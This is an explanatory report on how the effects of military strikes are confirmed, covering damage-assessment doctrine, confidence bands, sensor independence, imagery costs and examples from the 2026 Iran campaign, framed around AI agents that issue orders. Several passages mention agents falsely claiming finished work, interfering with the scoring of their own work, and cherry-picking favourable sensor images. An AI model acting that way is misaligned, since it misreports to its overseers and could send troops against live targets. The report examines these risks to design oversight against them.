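# Which military actions can have their effects independently confirmed, and what follows for AI autonomy

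## What it means to confirm the effect of a military action

Armed forces act to change something, such as whether an enemy radar works or a forward base has fuel. Effect confirmation means finding out whether that change happened, using evidence from the place where it should appear. In the US military, this is part of combat assessment, whose detailed methods mostly concern bombs and the damage they cause. For decades, the people who did this work checked actions that others had ordered. Software built on language models can now draft and send such orders and report what followed, so a commander may learn that a task is done from the same system that carried it out. Military policy has not settled how much autonomy, meaning freedom to act without human approval of each action, such a system should have. One proposal is to allow autonomy only where somebody else can check the result.

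### One strike, followed to its end

Suppose a headquarters wants an enemy command post to lose electricity before a raid at 0300. The post occupies one floor of a concrete building and gets its power from a diesel generator in the yard. An AI agent in the planning cell is responsible for cutting that power. It selects the generator as the target, assigns an aircraft already in the air and a guided bomb, and sends the order through the command software, with or without an officer's approval. At 0147 the software logs that the weapon has been released. The agent reads the entry and tells the commander that the strike is complete and the command post has no power.

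The log supports only a small part of that message, namely that the aircraft's systems signalled a bomb release. The bomb still has to steer to its target, hit it and explode. Its fuze may fail, or the coordinates may be those of a water tank. If it explodes a few metres from the generator, fragments may cut the fuel line and stop the engine, or they may only dent the housing and leave the engine running. If the engine does stop, the building may go dark, or a second generator in the basement may start within ten seconds, so that the staff upstairs lose power only briefly and keep working.

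Staff can easily confuse four things in their reporting, so this section names them separately. The report is the agent's statement to the commander. The receipt is the record a tool made when someone issued or executed a command; it contains nothing about what happened afterward outside that tool. The action is the attack, from the release of the bomb to its detonation. The effect is the change that the headquarters meant to cause, here the loss of power in the command post.

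| Event in the generator case | Evidence that would establish it | In the release log? |
|---|---|---|
| The order went out | The command software's own record | Yes |
| The bomb left the aircraft | Release signal, aircraft camera, pilot | Yes, if the signal is right |
| The bomb hit the generator | Video of the impact, later imagery | No |
| The generator stopped | Imagery of the wreck, loss of engine heat | No |
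| The command post lost power | Dark windows, silent radios, an observer nearby | No |
| The enemy could not direct its troops at 0300 | The behaviour of those troops | No |

Things can go wrong between any two rows. The agent's report may also go beyond the receipt or contradict it, since language-model agents have at times claimed to have finished work they had not done. But even an agent that copies the log accurately can mislead the commander, because "weapon released" and "no power" are three rows apart. Making the agent more honest would prevent false reports but would not solve the rest of the problem.

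Observers can also make the opposite mistake and credit an attack that failed. Suppose the bomb is a dud, but the occupants hear the aircraft and turn off all the lights in the building. An observer across the valley sees a dark building at 0150 and concludes that the bomb worked. For the moment, headquarters has roughly the result it wanted, but the attack damaged nothing and the post can go back to work at once. Confirming an effect therefore involves some judgement about what caused the change, as well as observing that it happened.

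The purpose of the order, rather than anything physical, determines where the action ends and the effect begins. If the headquarters had asked only for a wrecked generator, a clear photograph of the wreck would be enough to confirm the effect. It asked for a command post without power, so the photograph is good evidence of an intermediate event and weaker evidence of the effect. If it had asked that the enemy be unable to coordinate a defence at 0300, even a dark building would not show that this had been achieved. So we can't tell whether a strike can be confirmed until someone has said which row of the table the order was about. An agent that receives a vague order can choose the row itself, and the easiest row to report on is the one its own tools already log.

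### AI agents in staff work and targeting

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. The language model, the same kind of program that runs a chat assistant, produces text. Surrounding software treats some of that text as commands, executes them (a database search, say, or an entry in a tasking system) and returns the results as more text, which the model uses to produce its next step. Apart from its training and instructions, an agent has only what its tools return to go on. If the strike tool returns only a release time, the agent has a record that the weapon was released, and anything it writes about the building is an inference.

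Much of the discussion of such systems in military headquarters has concerned data handling. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, proposed using AI to condense field data from many sources on its way up to the commander, and to distil short guidance for the units below. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, wrote that commercial databases, which once stored records passively, were becoming "active reasoning engines", and urged the US defence department to consider how this would affect command before adopting them. By January 2026 Annett and Giordano, at the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, were describing AI systems across the department's networks that judge which data are worth having, rank patterns and present options to commanders, according to Small Wars Journal's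 *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). US forces also used AI for targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran, where they used the Maven targeting system together with Anthropic's language model Claude.

The agent in the generator case does more than select data and present options, because it also sends the order. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, treats this step as part of a vision in which autonomous systems take over surveillance, targeting, decision support and "perhaps one day" command, leaving humans a marginal role. The institute criticises this vision as technological determinism. But confirmation is already difficult when an agent only summarises the results of strikes ordered by humans, because the commander learns about the evidence through the agent.

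The usual safeguard is to require a human to approve each use of lethal force. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call this solution "as obvious as it is wrong", because an AI's request to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. They may be right, but approval and confirmation are separate checks. The officer who approves the attack on the generator at 0140 is judging a proposal, since the attack has not yet had any effect. Ten minutes later, the log entry is the same whether the officer approved carefully or carelessly, and in either case the headquarters doesn't know how the attack affected the building.

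### Levels of damage

The US Joint Staff sets out its method for judging effects in CJCSI 3162.02A, *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, dated 16 July 2021. This instruction replaced the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) and is the latest edition shown in their *Instructions*, an online list last updated in 2025. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the method was still being taught, in a five-day course on "the Combat Assessment methodology as outlined in CJCSI 3162". The syllabus omits the edition letter, so a newer edition with restricted circulation may exist.

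Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the only part of combat assessment that is mainly about the intended effect. It is the estimate of the physical, functional and system-wide damage that lethal or nonlethal force causes. Munitions effectiveness assessment concerns whether the weapon, including its fuze, worked as the planners had calculated. Collateral damage assessment concerns harm to people and things that were not the target, such as the houses across the street from the generator. Combat assessment may end in a recommendation to attack again, which the Joint Targeting School counts as a separate component. That recommendation is the practical reason for the other assessments. If assessors wrongly conclude that the command post has lost power, the raid will go in against a working headquarters, and if they miss a real outage, commanders will send another aircraft on an unnecessary strike.

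BDA has three phases. The first assesses physical damage, the visible or measurable harm to the part of the target that the weapon struck. For the generator, this means a torn housing, scorch marks, a crater at a known distance, and perhaps a pool of fuel. Imagery usually shows such damage well, and an analyst can often assess it from the picture alone with a handbook of damage indicators.

Some actions cause no physical damage. An operator who gains access to the building's electrical controls might open a circuit breaker, and a photograph taken afterwards would look the same as one taken before. For such actions, the Joint Staff replaces physical damage assessment with change assessment, in which the analyst looks for a change in the state of the targeted part, here a breaker that was closed and is now open. The method keeps the same structure for nonlethal force, but analysts still need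 evidence of the change, and an open breaker inside a locked cabinet is much harder to observe from outside than a crater.

Functional damage is the loss of the target's ability to do its job, and assessing it includes estimating how long the loss will last. The recovery time deserves as much attention as the loss. Suppose the bomb does cut the power at 0150, and the enemy has a spare generator on a truck an hour away. The effect is complete at 0200 but may be over by 0300, when the raid begins. With the open breaker, power could return as soon as someone walks to the basement and closes it. A finding about function therefore goes out of date, unlike a finding about a crater, so someone has to look again or state how long the finding should hold.

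At the level of the target system, analysts ask how losing the target affected the system it belonged to. If the command post was one of four that could direct the district's air defences, and the other three took over its sector within minutes, the attack may have destroyed the post's function but barely affected the system's. Physical evidence from a single site is not enough to establish this, so the analyst also needs evidence from the other three posts and some model of how the four share their work. In the Joint Targeting School's course, the exercise on target systems takes three hours, compared with two for the exercise on a single target such as a power station or a bunker, and the students' work includes requests for further information.

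### The Joint Staff's generator example

The Joint Staff's instruction uses the example of a generator to show how physical and functional damage can differ. An attack destroys a generator that powers a building. If it was the building's only source of power, the building's function also counts as destroyed. If the building has two backup generators at unknown locations, the same physical damage counts as light functional damage.

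Functional damage is light when a target loses less than 15 percent of its function, moderate at 15 to 45 percent, and severe above 45 percent. Destruction is the highest level.

In this example, a count of equipment would put the loss at one generator out of three, or 33 percent, which falls in the moderate band. The light rating makes sense only if the analyst is looking at the supply of power to the building and assumes that the backups can carry most of the load. The rating therefore measures what the building can still do, and lost equipment matters only if it reduces that.

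The imagery of the strike also does not show the backups, which change the rating from destroyed to light. Analysts knew about them beforehand. An analyst who does not know about them will look at a perfect photograph of the wrecked generator, follow the method correctly and report that the attack destroyed the building's function. More or better pictures of the yard would not correct the mistake, though a picture of the building's windows might.

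Nobody can attack the backups or photograph them to see whether they are running, because their locations are unknown. The assessment ends with a request for intelligence about the building's wiring, which may take far longer to get than the raid allows.

The bands give analysts a common vocabulary, but the percentages behind them are much better defined for some targets than for others. A power station that could deliver 100 megawatts and now delivers 60 has lost 40 percent of its function, which is moderate damage. A command post has no such unit. Analysts could count messages sent, orders that reached the troops in time, or staff still at their desks, and the three counts could place the same attack in three different bands.

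### How sure the analyst is

The analyst states a level of confidence alongside the level of damage. "Confirmed" means 95 percent or more, "probable" means 50 to 94 percent, and "possible" means below 50 percent. These labels describe how sure the analyst is, not how severe the damage is, so an analyst can report "confirmed light damage" or "possible destruction." "Possible" includes both damage that the analyst thinks is almost as likely as not, at 45 percent, and damage that the analyst thinks very likely did not occur, at 10 percent.

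Even a finding rated "confirmed" can be wrong. If a headquarters has 200 findings, each with exactly a 95 percent chance of being correct, it should expect about ten to be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for generators, but for an agent that will launch its next action based on each finding, it depends on what that action is.

Confidence tends to fall as one moves from the physical level to the functional one, and some simple arithmetic (an illustration, with invented figures) shows how quickly. Suppose the only evidence is a picture of the yard, and the analyst must infer the state of the command post from it. The post is dark as a result of the attack if the bomb destroyed the generator and no backup took over:

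P(post dark) = P(generator destroyed) × P(no working backup, given that the generator is destroyed)

Suppose an excellent picture makes the analyst 97 percent sure about the generator, and fair knowledge of the building puts the chance that there is no working backup at 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 58 percent for the functional finding, which is therefore only probable, although the physical finding is confirmed and nobody has made a mistake. If a conclusion about the air defence system needs one more condition, such as that the other posts did not take over, and the analyst gives that 80 percent, the figure drops to about 47 percent and the label to "possible". To call the functional finding confirmed with the same picture, the analyst would have to be about 98 percent sure that there is no working backup, which is hard to establish when it could be in the basement of an enemy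 building.

The calculation applies only when the analyst infers the effect from the wreckage. Someone who observes that the building's lights have gone out and its radio transmissions have stopped can be highly confident that it has lost power, without knowing how many generators it had. The cause is still uncertain, because the occupants might have switched everything off on purpose. But observing the final effect directly avoids multiplying the uncertainties of the earlier steps, so confirmation depends heavily on whether anyone can make that observation.

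Labels such as "confirmed" and "probable" are also easy to lose as a report moves up the chain of command. A finding such as "generator destroyed, confirmed; command post without power, probable; recovery time unknown" has three parts, and a busy commander will want one. Matei and Reed propose that AI do this condensing. They regard the resulting difference between what the commander knows and what the units know as a defining pillar of command, while others have treated it as a limitation. Their view has a good case behind it for fuel states or road conditions, but a damage summary that reads "target struck, power cut" omits the word "probable" and presents a 58 percent judgement as fact. Human staffs also drop such qualifiers, but an AI agent that bases later steps on its own summaries may do so several times in one night, with no officer involved who remembers the original wording.

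### Performance and effectiveness

During an operation, staff officers use measures of performance to track whether a force carried out its own task, and measures of effectiveness to track whether the state of the world changed. For the strike on the generator, measures of performance might include whether the aircraft released the bomb before 0200 and how far from the aim point it landed. A measure of effectiveness might be the number of radio messages that leave the command post each hour.

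A measure of effectiveness requires a comparison over time. If the post sent four messages in the hour after the strike, that is informative if it had been sending forty an hour over the previous three nights, but probably noise if it had been sending five. Someone therefore has to record a baseline before the action, and an agent that first considers a target at 0130 and attacks it at 0147 may have lost the only chance to get one.

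Performance is easier to measure than effectiveness because the data come automatically from the force's own systems. Data about effectiveness have to come from the target, where the enemy has an interest in hiding or faking them, so receipts are nearly useless for measuring it. An agent ordered to "strike the generator by 0200" can use its log, and perhaps a frame of video, to show that it complied. Those records can't show that it met an order to "keep the command post without power from 0300 to 0400." The second order is better, but the agent needs a sensor that can see the building to confirm the result. Without one, its reports of effect will still measure only performance.

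The line between the two indicators depends on the level of command. The pilot's squadron may regard the wrecked generator as its effect, while the headquarters that planned the raid regards it as a task toward cutting power to a command post. A still higher headquarters might treat both the power loss and the raid as tasks toward something else. Whether an event counts as an effect therefore depends on whose order is under examination and what that order was for.

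Annett and Giordano's "active reasoning engines" make the distinction harder to keep. Older systems stored the release log separately from an officer's signed assessment of it. When the same software stores the record and reasons about it, a commander who asks whether the post has power may get a fluent answer inferred from the release time, the weapon's usual reliability and the layout of the building. Those inputs may be accurate and the answer may well be correct, but it is not a confirmation, because none of the information came from the command post after 0147.

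The generator is, in most respects, easy to assess. It stands outdoors, gives off heat when it runs and looks different when it is broken. The seven kinds of target that have their own lesson at the Joint Targeting School share this advantage to varying degrees: hardened structures, buildings, electric power, petroleum facilities, transport routes, ground forces with their equipment, and ships with their ports. No lesson covers computer networks, radio broadcasts or a population's opinions, although change assessment gives the method some room for actions that leave no wreckage. Yet an agent with access to a headquarters' software could just as easily send a convoy, jam a frequency, alter an enemy's database, place messages before a foreign audience or pass an order to an allied brigade. Each of these actions produces a receipt within seconds, and the receipts look much alike. For which of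 them can someone observe the last link, the change that the order was meant to bring about? And can they observe it in the part that the action touched, in that part's function, or in the larger system to which it belongs?

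## When a confirmation is independent, fast and cheap

An observer who can see whether an order had its intended effect may still be of little help to the commander. If an observer sent to watch the command post got its location from the agent, both may have the wrong building. The observer's report may also arrive after the raid has begun, or take more resources to get than the raid justifies.

A confirmation is independent if the agent cannot write to the sensor, the sensor does not reuse the agent's inputs, and the adversary cannot easily feed false evidence to both the agent and the sensor. It is fast if it arrives before the next action that depends on it. It is cheap if it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Whether a confirmation passes these tests depends on the order and the circumstances as much as the equipment, so the same camera can pass for one order and fail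 for the next.

### Independence

Few headquarters would knowingly let an agent write to a sensor, since it could then delete an image or edit an analyst's entry, but it is easier to overlook an agent's influence over what the sensor collects. Suppose the agent may request camera passes over the yard and forward the results, and each pass has a 10 percent chance of wrongly showing success when the bomb missed. If the agent requests up to five passes and forwards the first one that shows success, the chance of misleading the commander after a miss rises from 10 percent to about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵, provided the errors of the five passes are unrelated), although every image is genuine. Agents have at times interfered with the scoring of their own work, so an agent barred from writing to the sensor should also be barred from choosing when the camera looks and which images the commander sees.

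An analyst can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Say the agent took the generator's position from an old plan of the yard, and a water tank now stands there. The agent sends the same coordinates to the aircraft and to the drone that will film the result. The bomb hits the tank, the drone films torn metal where the generator was expected, and the analyst, who has the agent's target description on the screen, confirms that the generator was destroyed. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the general form of this error. The commander learns of effects on the ground through the same data systems that informed the decision, so staff infer outcomes instead of observing them, and the operation looks more precise than it is. The essay offers no cases or measurements, so how often this happens is an open question. A headquarters can reduce the risk by giving the analyst a description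 of the building but not the coordinates.

Adding sensors does not help much if the enemy can deceive all of them in one step. When the occupants of the command post switch off their lights, they mislead the agent's aircraft, an observer across the valley and a satellite overhead, even if the three operate independently. Fooling a radio receiver is harder, because the staff would also have to stop transmitting, and then they could not direct their troops unless they had a buried cable. Good evidence that a target has lost a function is often something the enemy can fake only by giving up that function. Decoys and forged position reports work because convincing false signs can be easy to produce.

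### What a second positive reading adds

An illustration with invented figures puts a value on independence. Before anyone has looked at the yard, the planners believe that 80 percent of strikes like this one succeed. A sensor gives a positive reading, a "yes", in 95 percent of real successes and in 10 percent of failures. After one yes, the probability of success is

P(success | yes) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 97.4 percent

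The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 strikes, of which 800 succeed and 200 fail.

| Evidence | Successes that pass | Failures that pass | Belief in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor yet | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One yes | 760 | 20 | 97.4% |
| A second, independent yes | 722 | 2 | 99.7% |
| A second yes from a sensor that repeats half of the first one's false positives | 722 | 10 | 98.6% |
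| A second yes from a sensor that shares every error | 760 | 20 | 97.4% |

A second sensor that shares every error with the first catches none of the failures the first one missed, so its positive reading should not raise confidence that a strike succeeded. Staff who mistake it for an independent sensor will be 99.7 percent confident and expect about 3 failures in every 1,000 strikes with two positive readings, when they should expect about 26.

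The result also depends on the starting estimate. If an unfamiliar kind of action succeeds only 30 percent of the time, one positive reading from the same sensor raises the probability of success to about 80 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 97.5 percent. The calculation must not count the same evidence twice. If the agent reports success only because the weapon usually works, the starting estimate already includes that reasoning, so the report should not raise it.

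### Four hard cases

A drone's own camera gives good evidence of a hit. A headquarters can send the video straight to an analyst over a link that the agent cannot alter, which meets the condition that the agent cannot write to the sensor. But the drone probably flew to coordinates that the agent supplied, so the video may clearly show a hit on the wrong target. If the drone is the weapon, the video also stops at impact and doesn't show the effect. Video from a separate drone is much better evidence if its crew finds the target from their own maps.

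Asking a second AI model to read the same image costs almost nothing, but the model can only reread what the camera recorded. If the picture shows the wrong building, or one whose occupants have turned off the lights, even a careful reading will not correct the error. The same limit applies to human reviewers. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, notes that when a classifier labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the label against the sensor data. That check does not test whether the sensor data are accurate. With generative models, Pfaff notes, the operator often has no access to a reality against which to compare the output.

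Research on language models gives little reason to count on a second model to catch the first one's misreadings of pictures, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A second model checking an agent's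 damage report would likewise tend to approve any misreading it shared with the agent.

Polling more models does not reliably solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

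These studies used text, so they don't show how often two models misread the same drone video. Their measures also need some adjustment, because damage questions often have a yes-or-no answer, and two models that both get such a question wrong must give the same answer. A commander needs to know how often the second model errs when the first has erred. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this. Of all pairs of answers with at least one error, it counts the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A headquarters could calculate that share from old strike images with known outcomes. Until then, it would be prudent to treat the second model's yes as very little additional evidence.

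A partner's satellite is out of the agent's reach and has its own equipment, so it does better on both counts. It loses some of that advantage if the agent writes the request, because the agent then chooses what the partner photographs. The partner can also withhold the picture. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Californian satellite company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf region by four days, then by two weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said this was its own decision, meant to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians. In April it agreed to a US government request to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, according to Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*. Planet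 restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). An ally that relied on Planet's commercial archive to check the US government's strike reports would have lost that check for months because the same government asked Planet to withhold the images.

Reporters don't rely on the agent to tell them where to look, so a press report can reveal an effect that nobody at headquarters thought to check for. On 28 February 2026, a strike in Minab, in southern Iran, hit a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and badly damaged a girls' school. Iran says 175 people died at the school. A preliminary assessment found that the United States had probably carried out the strike, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). CBS News used images from Planet, and the Washington Post and other outlets also used images from Planet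 and its competitor Vantor. An officer who reads four articles about a strike may therefore have only one independent confirmation, because all four could rely on the same satellite pass.

Armed forces also deliberately mislead the press. After Argentine aircraft attacked British troops at Bluff Cove in 1982, the British military misled reporters into publishing estimates of 400 to 900 killed and wounded, when fewer than 50 had died, according to the encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment*. An Argentine officer who used newspapers to confirm the effect of the attack would have been relying on the target's own account.

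### Delay and backlog

A one-hour delay is short if nobody will act on the finding until next week, but too long for a crew that must decide within seconds whether to fire again. In the generator case, the bomb falls at 0147 and the raid begins at 0300, so the finding must arrive within 73 minutes, less the time the headquarters needs to call off the raid. The delay includes the wait for a sensor to reach the place, the transmission of the data and the analyst's work, so a faster camera doesn't help if its pictures then wait in a queue.

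An agent that keeps acting while it waits for confirmation accumulates actions whose results nobody knows. Their number is the rate of action multiplied by the delay, so one action every 2 minutes with a delay of 60 minutes leaves 30 unconfirmed. If 80 percent of the actions succeed, about six of the 30 have failed, and neither the agent nor its commander knows which. The damage is limited if the actions are unrelated, since someone can repeat the failed ones later. But if five of them form a chain in which each depends on the one before, the chance that the whole chain has worked is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

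That calculation assumes the delay stays at 60 minutes. An agent that acts every 2 minutes takes 720 actions a day. If the analysts can assess only 200 a day, the backlog grows by 520 a day for as long as both rates hold. After a week it reaches 3,640, and a new action would wait about 18 days to be assessed.

A team that can handle slightly more work than arrives on average can still fall far behind, because work arrives in bursts. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and random working times, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 / (capacity − arrival rate). If a team can assess 10 actions an hour, each assessment is finished an average of one hour after the action arrives when 9 arrive per hour, and ten hours after when 9.9 arrive.

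Annett and Giordano expect commanders to be tempted to skip sustained checking because it uses up time that the AI was supposed to save. A headquarters with a growing backlog could instead slow the agent down, assign more analysts, or assess a random sample. Checking 200 of 720 actions would give a fair estimate of the failure rate, but it would not reveal which of the other 520 had failed, and the next step may depend on one of those.

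### Cost, and the price of a satellite picture

Part of the cost of confirmation is the sensor, and this part is easy to estimate because commercial satellite companies and their resellers publish prices. The table uses prices from EOS Data Analytics' *High Resolution Imagery Price List* (undated), LandInfo (2026) and SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025). Where a price is per square kilometre, the table multiplies it by the smallest area a customer can order.

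| Satellite | Finest detail | Published revisit | Smallest new order | Emergency price | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSky Gen-3 | 35 cm | 15 times a day | $1,100–1,800 | $3,500 | EOS Data Analytics |
| SuperView NEO-1 | 30 cm | Daily | $2,500 | $8,800 | EOS Data Analytics |
| KOMPSAT-3A | 40 cm | 1.5 days | $2,400 | $5,800 | EOS Data Analytics |
| BJ3B | 30 cm | 5 days | $1,200 | $3,500 | EOS Data Analytics |
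| Vantor (WorldView) | 30 cm | Not listed | $812.50 | Not listed | LandInfo |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | Not listed | $3,250 | Not listed | LandInfo |
| Umbra (radar) | 25 cm | Not listed | $3,250 | Not listed | SkyFi |

Images of a war zone are likely to cost more. LandInfo lists an 80 percent surcharge on Vantor's 30 cm images for regions in high demand, and another $20 per square kilometre for an image with no more than 5 percent cloud. If both apply to the base price, the $812.50 order comes to about $1,960. An image from before the strike can be much cheaper, if a satellite happened to take one. SkyFi's *How does your pricing work?* lists existing images from $20, compared with $175 for a new one.

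Advertised revisit times don't guarantee that a picture will arrive in time to be used during an operation. Fifteen evenly spaced passes a day would be 96 minutes apart. BlackSky's product page, *Gen-3*, advertises hourly revisits and delivery in as little as 60 minutes after collection. Even with 60-minute delivery, passes 96 minutes apart would get a picture to the headquarters before 0300 only if a satellite passed within 13 minutes after the strike, a chance of about 14 percent. The picture would also be taken at night, when an ordinary camera records little except lights. *Resolution, Accuracy and Scale*, from Maxar (now Vantor), offers guaranteed 30 cm imagery within 24 hours, which is soon enough to help decide whether to attack again the next day but not soon enough for this raid.

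Whether $3,500 is cheap depends on what a mistake would cost. Call the loss from acting on a false success L and the cost of an unnecessary second strike R. With the sensor from the earlier example, and if the headquarters acts on its reading, the check is worth buying when it costs less than

0.20 × 0.90 × L − 0.80 × 0.05 × R

The first product is the chance that the strike failed and the sensor detects the failure, and the second is the chance that the strike worked but the sensor misses the success. If a second strike costs $50,000 (again an invented figure), the $3,500 image is worth buying once L exceeds about $31,000. A raid against a working headquarters would cause a far larger loss than that, in lives as well as money, but a wrong entry in a supply table usually would not. An agent that ordered an emergency image for each of its 720 daily actions would spend about $2.5 million a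 day, less whatever it saved when one image covered several targets.

Analysts may be scarcer than images. At 20 minutes per assessment, 720 actions a day require 240 hours of work, or 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Confirmation can also put its sources at risk. A drone that circles the yard for a better view may be shot down, and the observer across the valley may be captured. Using a finding can reveal how the headquarters got it. If only an intercepted message showed that the command post was still working, the enemy may infer from a second strike ten minutes later that someone is listening to its radios, and it may change its codes. The headquarters would then have confirmed the effect on one generator but lost a source that would have confirmed many other effects.

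### When the sensor finds nothing

A false negative occurs when the action worked but the sensor does not detect it. In the earlier example, the sensor gives a negative reading for 40 of the 800 successful strikes and 180 of the 200 failures. After a single negative reading, the chance that the strike succeeded is therefore 40 in 220, or about 18 percent. That is low enough to justify a second attack in many cases, although nearly one in five of those attacks would endanger the houses across the street again to hit a target that had already lost its power.

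A negative reading should lower belief in success more when the sensor was more likely to detect a success. A poorer sensor might give a positive reading in 20 percent of successes and 2 percent of failures. A positive reading from it raises belief from 80 to about 98 percent, slightly more than one from the better sensor does. A negative reading lowers belief only to about 77 percent, because the sensor misses most successes. An agent that treats both sensors' negative readings alike will either attack again too often or ignore good evidence that an attack failed.

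Sometimes a check produces no reading, and software that stores only yes or no will record a false answer. By default, the Vantor images that LandInfo sells may have up to 15 percent cloud cover, which is nearly 4 square kilometres of the minimum order of 25. An image can therefore meet the contract even if cloud hides the yard. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but it will probably not show a cut fuel line. Radio silence from the command post may mean that the power is out, that the staff are keeping quiet, or that the receiver is out of range.

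The timing of the observation also matters. A diesel generator stays warm for a while after it stops, so a heat sensor passing over at 0155 may show it as still running even though the strike worked. A pass at 0230 would be more likely to give the correct result, but the headquarters would have only half an hour to use that result.

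## Strikes and missile interceptions

Strikes have a longer record of later checks than most military actions. After several air campaigns, investigators inspected the sites or reviewed the records and compared what they found with the armed forces' claims. The claims varied widely in accuracy, largely because some targets are much easier to see than others.

### How analysts assess a strike

The first account of a strike usually comes from the people who carried it out. A returning crew reports what it attacked, when, and what it saw, which may be a flash and some smoke if it released the bomb from several kilometres up. Video from the aircraft's targeting camera is better evidence because analysts can replay it. It shows where the bomb landed, but hot dust often fills the picture at impact, and the aircraft may turn away before the dust clears. The report and the video arrive within hours,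 or within minutes over a data link, and any mistake in the crew's target coordinates appears in both.

Imagery from a drone, a reconnaissance aircraft or a satellite comes next. The analyst compares it with a picture from before the strike, measures how far the crater is from the aim point, and looks for collapsed roofs, burn marks and missing equipment. Radio receivers can help show whether the target still works. If a radar that transmitted every night for a month goes silent at the moment of impact, the silence is probably related to the strike. But operators also switch radars off to avoid the next missile, so a week of silence is much stronger evidence of damage than an hour.

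All-source analysts combine these pieces with other available evidence, such as an informant's account or the enemy's own messages. Disagreements between sources can be the most useful evidence. If the cockpit video shows a direct hit but the radar transmits again the next evening, either the crew hit the wrong object or the enemy has repaired or replaced the radar, and another image may show which.

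This work is slow even for a force with many sensors. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US air campaign against Iran, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that battle damage assessment would "take some time", according to Janes, and the strikes continued while the assessment was under way.

### What a picture from above can show

A bridge is a nearly ideal target for damage assessment because it can't move and its location is known. If a span has fallen into the river, one picture shows both the physical damage and the loss of function, since trucks can't cross the gap. The enemy may still bring supplies over by ferry or pontoon, so assessing the effect on the supply system takes several nights of watching traffic.

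Physical damage to runways is nearly as easy to confirm, since craters show up clearly on pale concrete. Judging whether aircraft can still use a runway requires measuring the clear stretches between craters. Two craters that divide a 2,400-metre runway into thirds leave no clear stretch longer than 800 metres, which is too short for most fighter jets. Filling one crater opens a 1,600-metre stretch, which may be enough. A repair crew can do this in hours, so a correct finding that the runway is closed may be out of date by the next morning.

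Commercial satellites recorded a lot of this kind of damage at the start of the 2026 campaign. KIOS's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026), an NPR report from the second day, showed burning ships at the Konarak naval base and nearby hardened aircraft shelters that precision weapons had hit. NDTV's *Iran's Defences Shattered, Satellite Photos Show Devastation Across Sites* (2026) showed craters in an airstrip at a drone base. Vantor photographed a radar at Zahedan airbase on 26 February and its wreck on 1 March, and CBS News' *Satellite images show Iranian sites before and after airstrikes* (2026) paired the two pictures, which confirm the physical damage to the radar. A hole in a shelter's roof shows that a weapon hit it, but an analyst cannot tell from the hole whether an aircraft was inside.

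Damage to ordinary buildings is also hard to assess. A bomb with a delayed fuze can pass through the roof and explode two floors down, leaving only a small hole visible from above. The hole looks the same whether the room below held a headquarters or old furniture.

Damage to tunnels is harder to confirm, because a strike may never reach the missiles or aircraft inside. Iran keeps long-range missiles deep inside mountains, and the images in the NPR report indicated that strikes had hit some of those tunnels in the north. Images can show a blocked entrance, but not how many missiles are behind it or whether there is an unknown second exit. Blocked entrances can also be reopened. In October, *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) described satellite images of an airbase with underground hangars and taxiway tunnels. Strikes had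 hit the base earlier, and the images showed cleared wreckage and new construction. The building work is good evidence that Iran still has plans for the base, but it doesn't show what happened to any aircraft inside.

Some weapons explode in the air and spray fragments over antennas, trucks or people, leaving no proper crater. A fragment can ruin a radar through a hole a centimetre wide, but the best commercial images in the earlier price table show details of about 25 to 35 centimetres, so the ruined radar may look untouched. If trees or a camouflage net cover the target area, the analyst may not know whether a vehicle was there before the strike. The cover also hides any damage afterwards, although burning fuel can help reveal a hit.

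### Estimated damage assessment

Sometimes no usable evidence arrives. Cloud covers the target for a week, or every drone is busy elsewhere. The Joint Staff's method then permits an estimated damage assessment, a figure that analysts compute from the known reliability of the weapon. With invented numbers for a single guided bomb, the calculation might look like this:

P(damage) = P(release works) × P(guidance works) × P(fuze works) × P(damage, given an explosion at the aim point)

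= 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 71 percent

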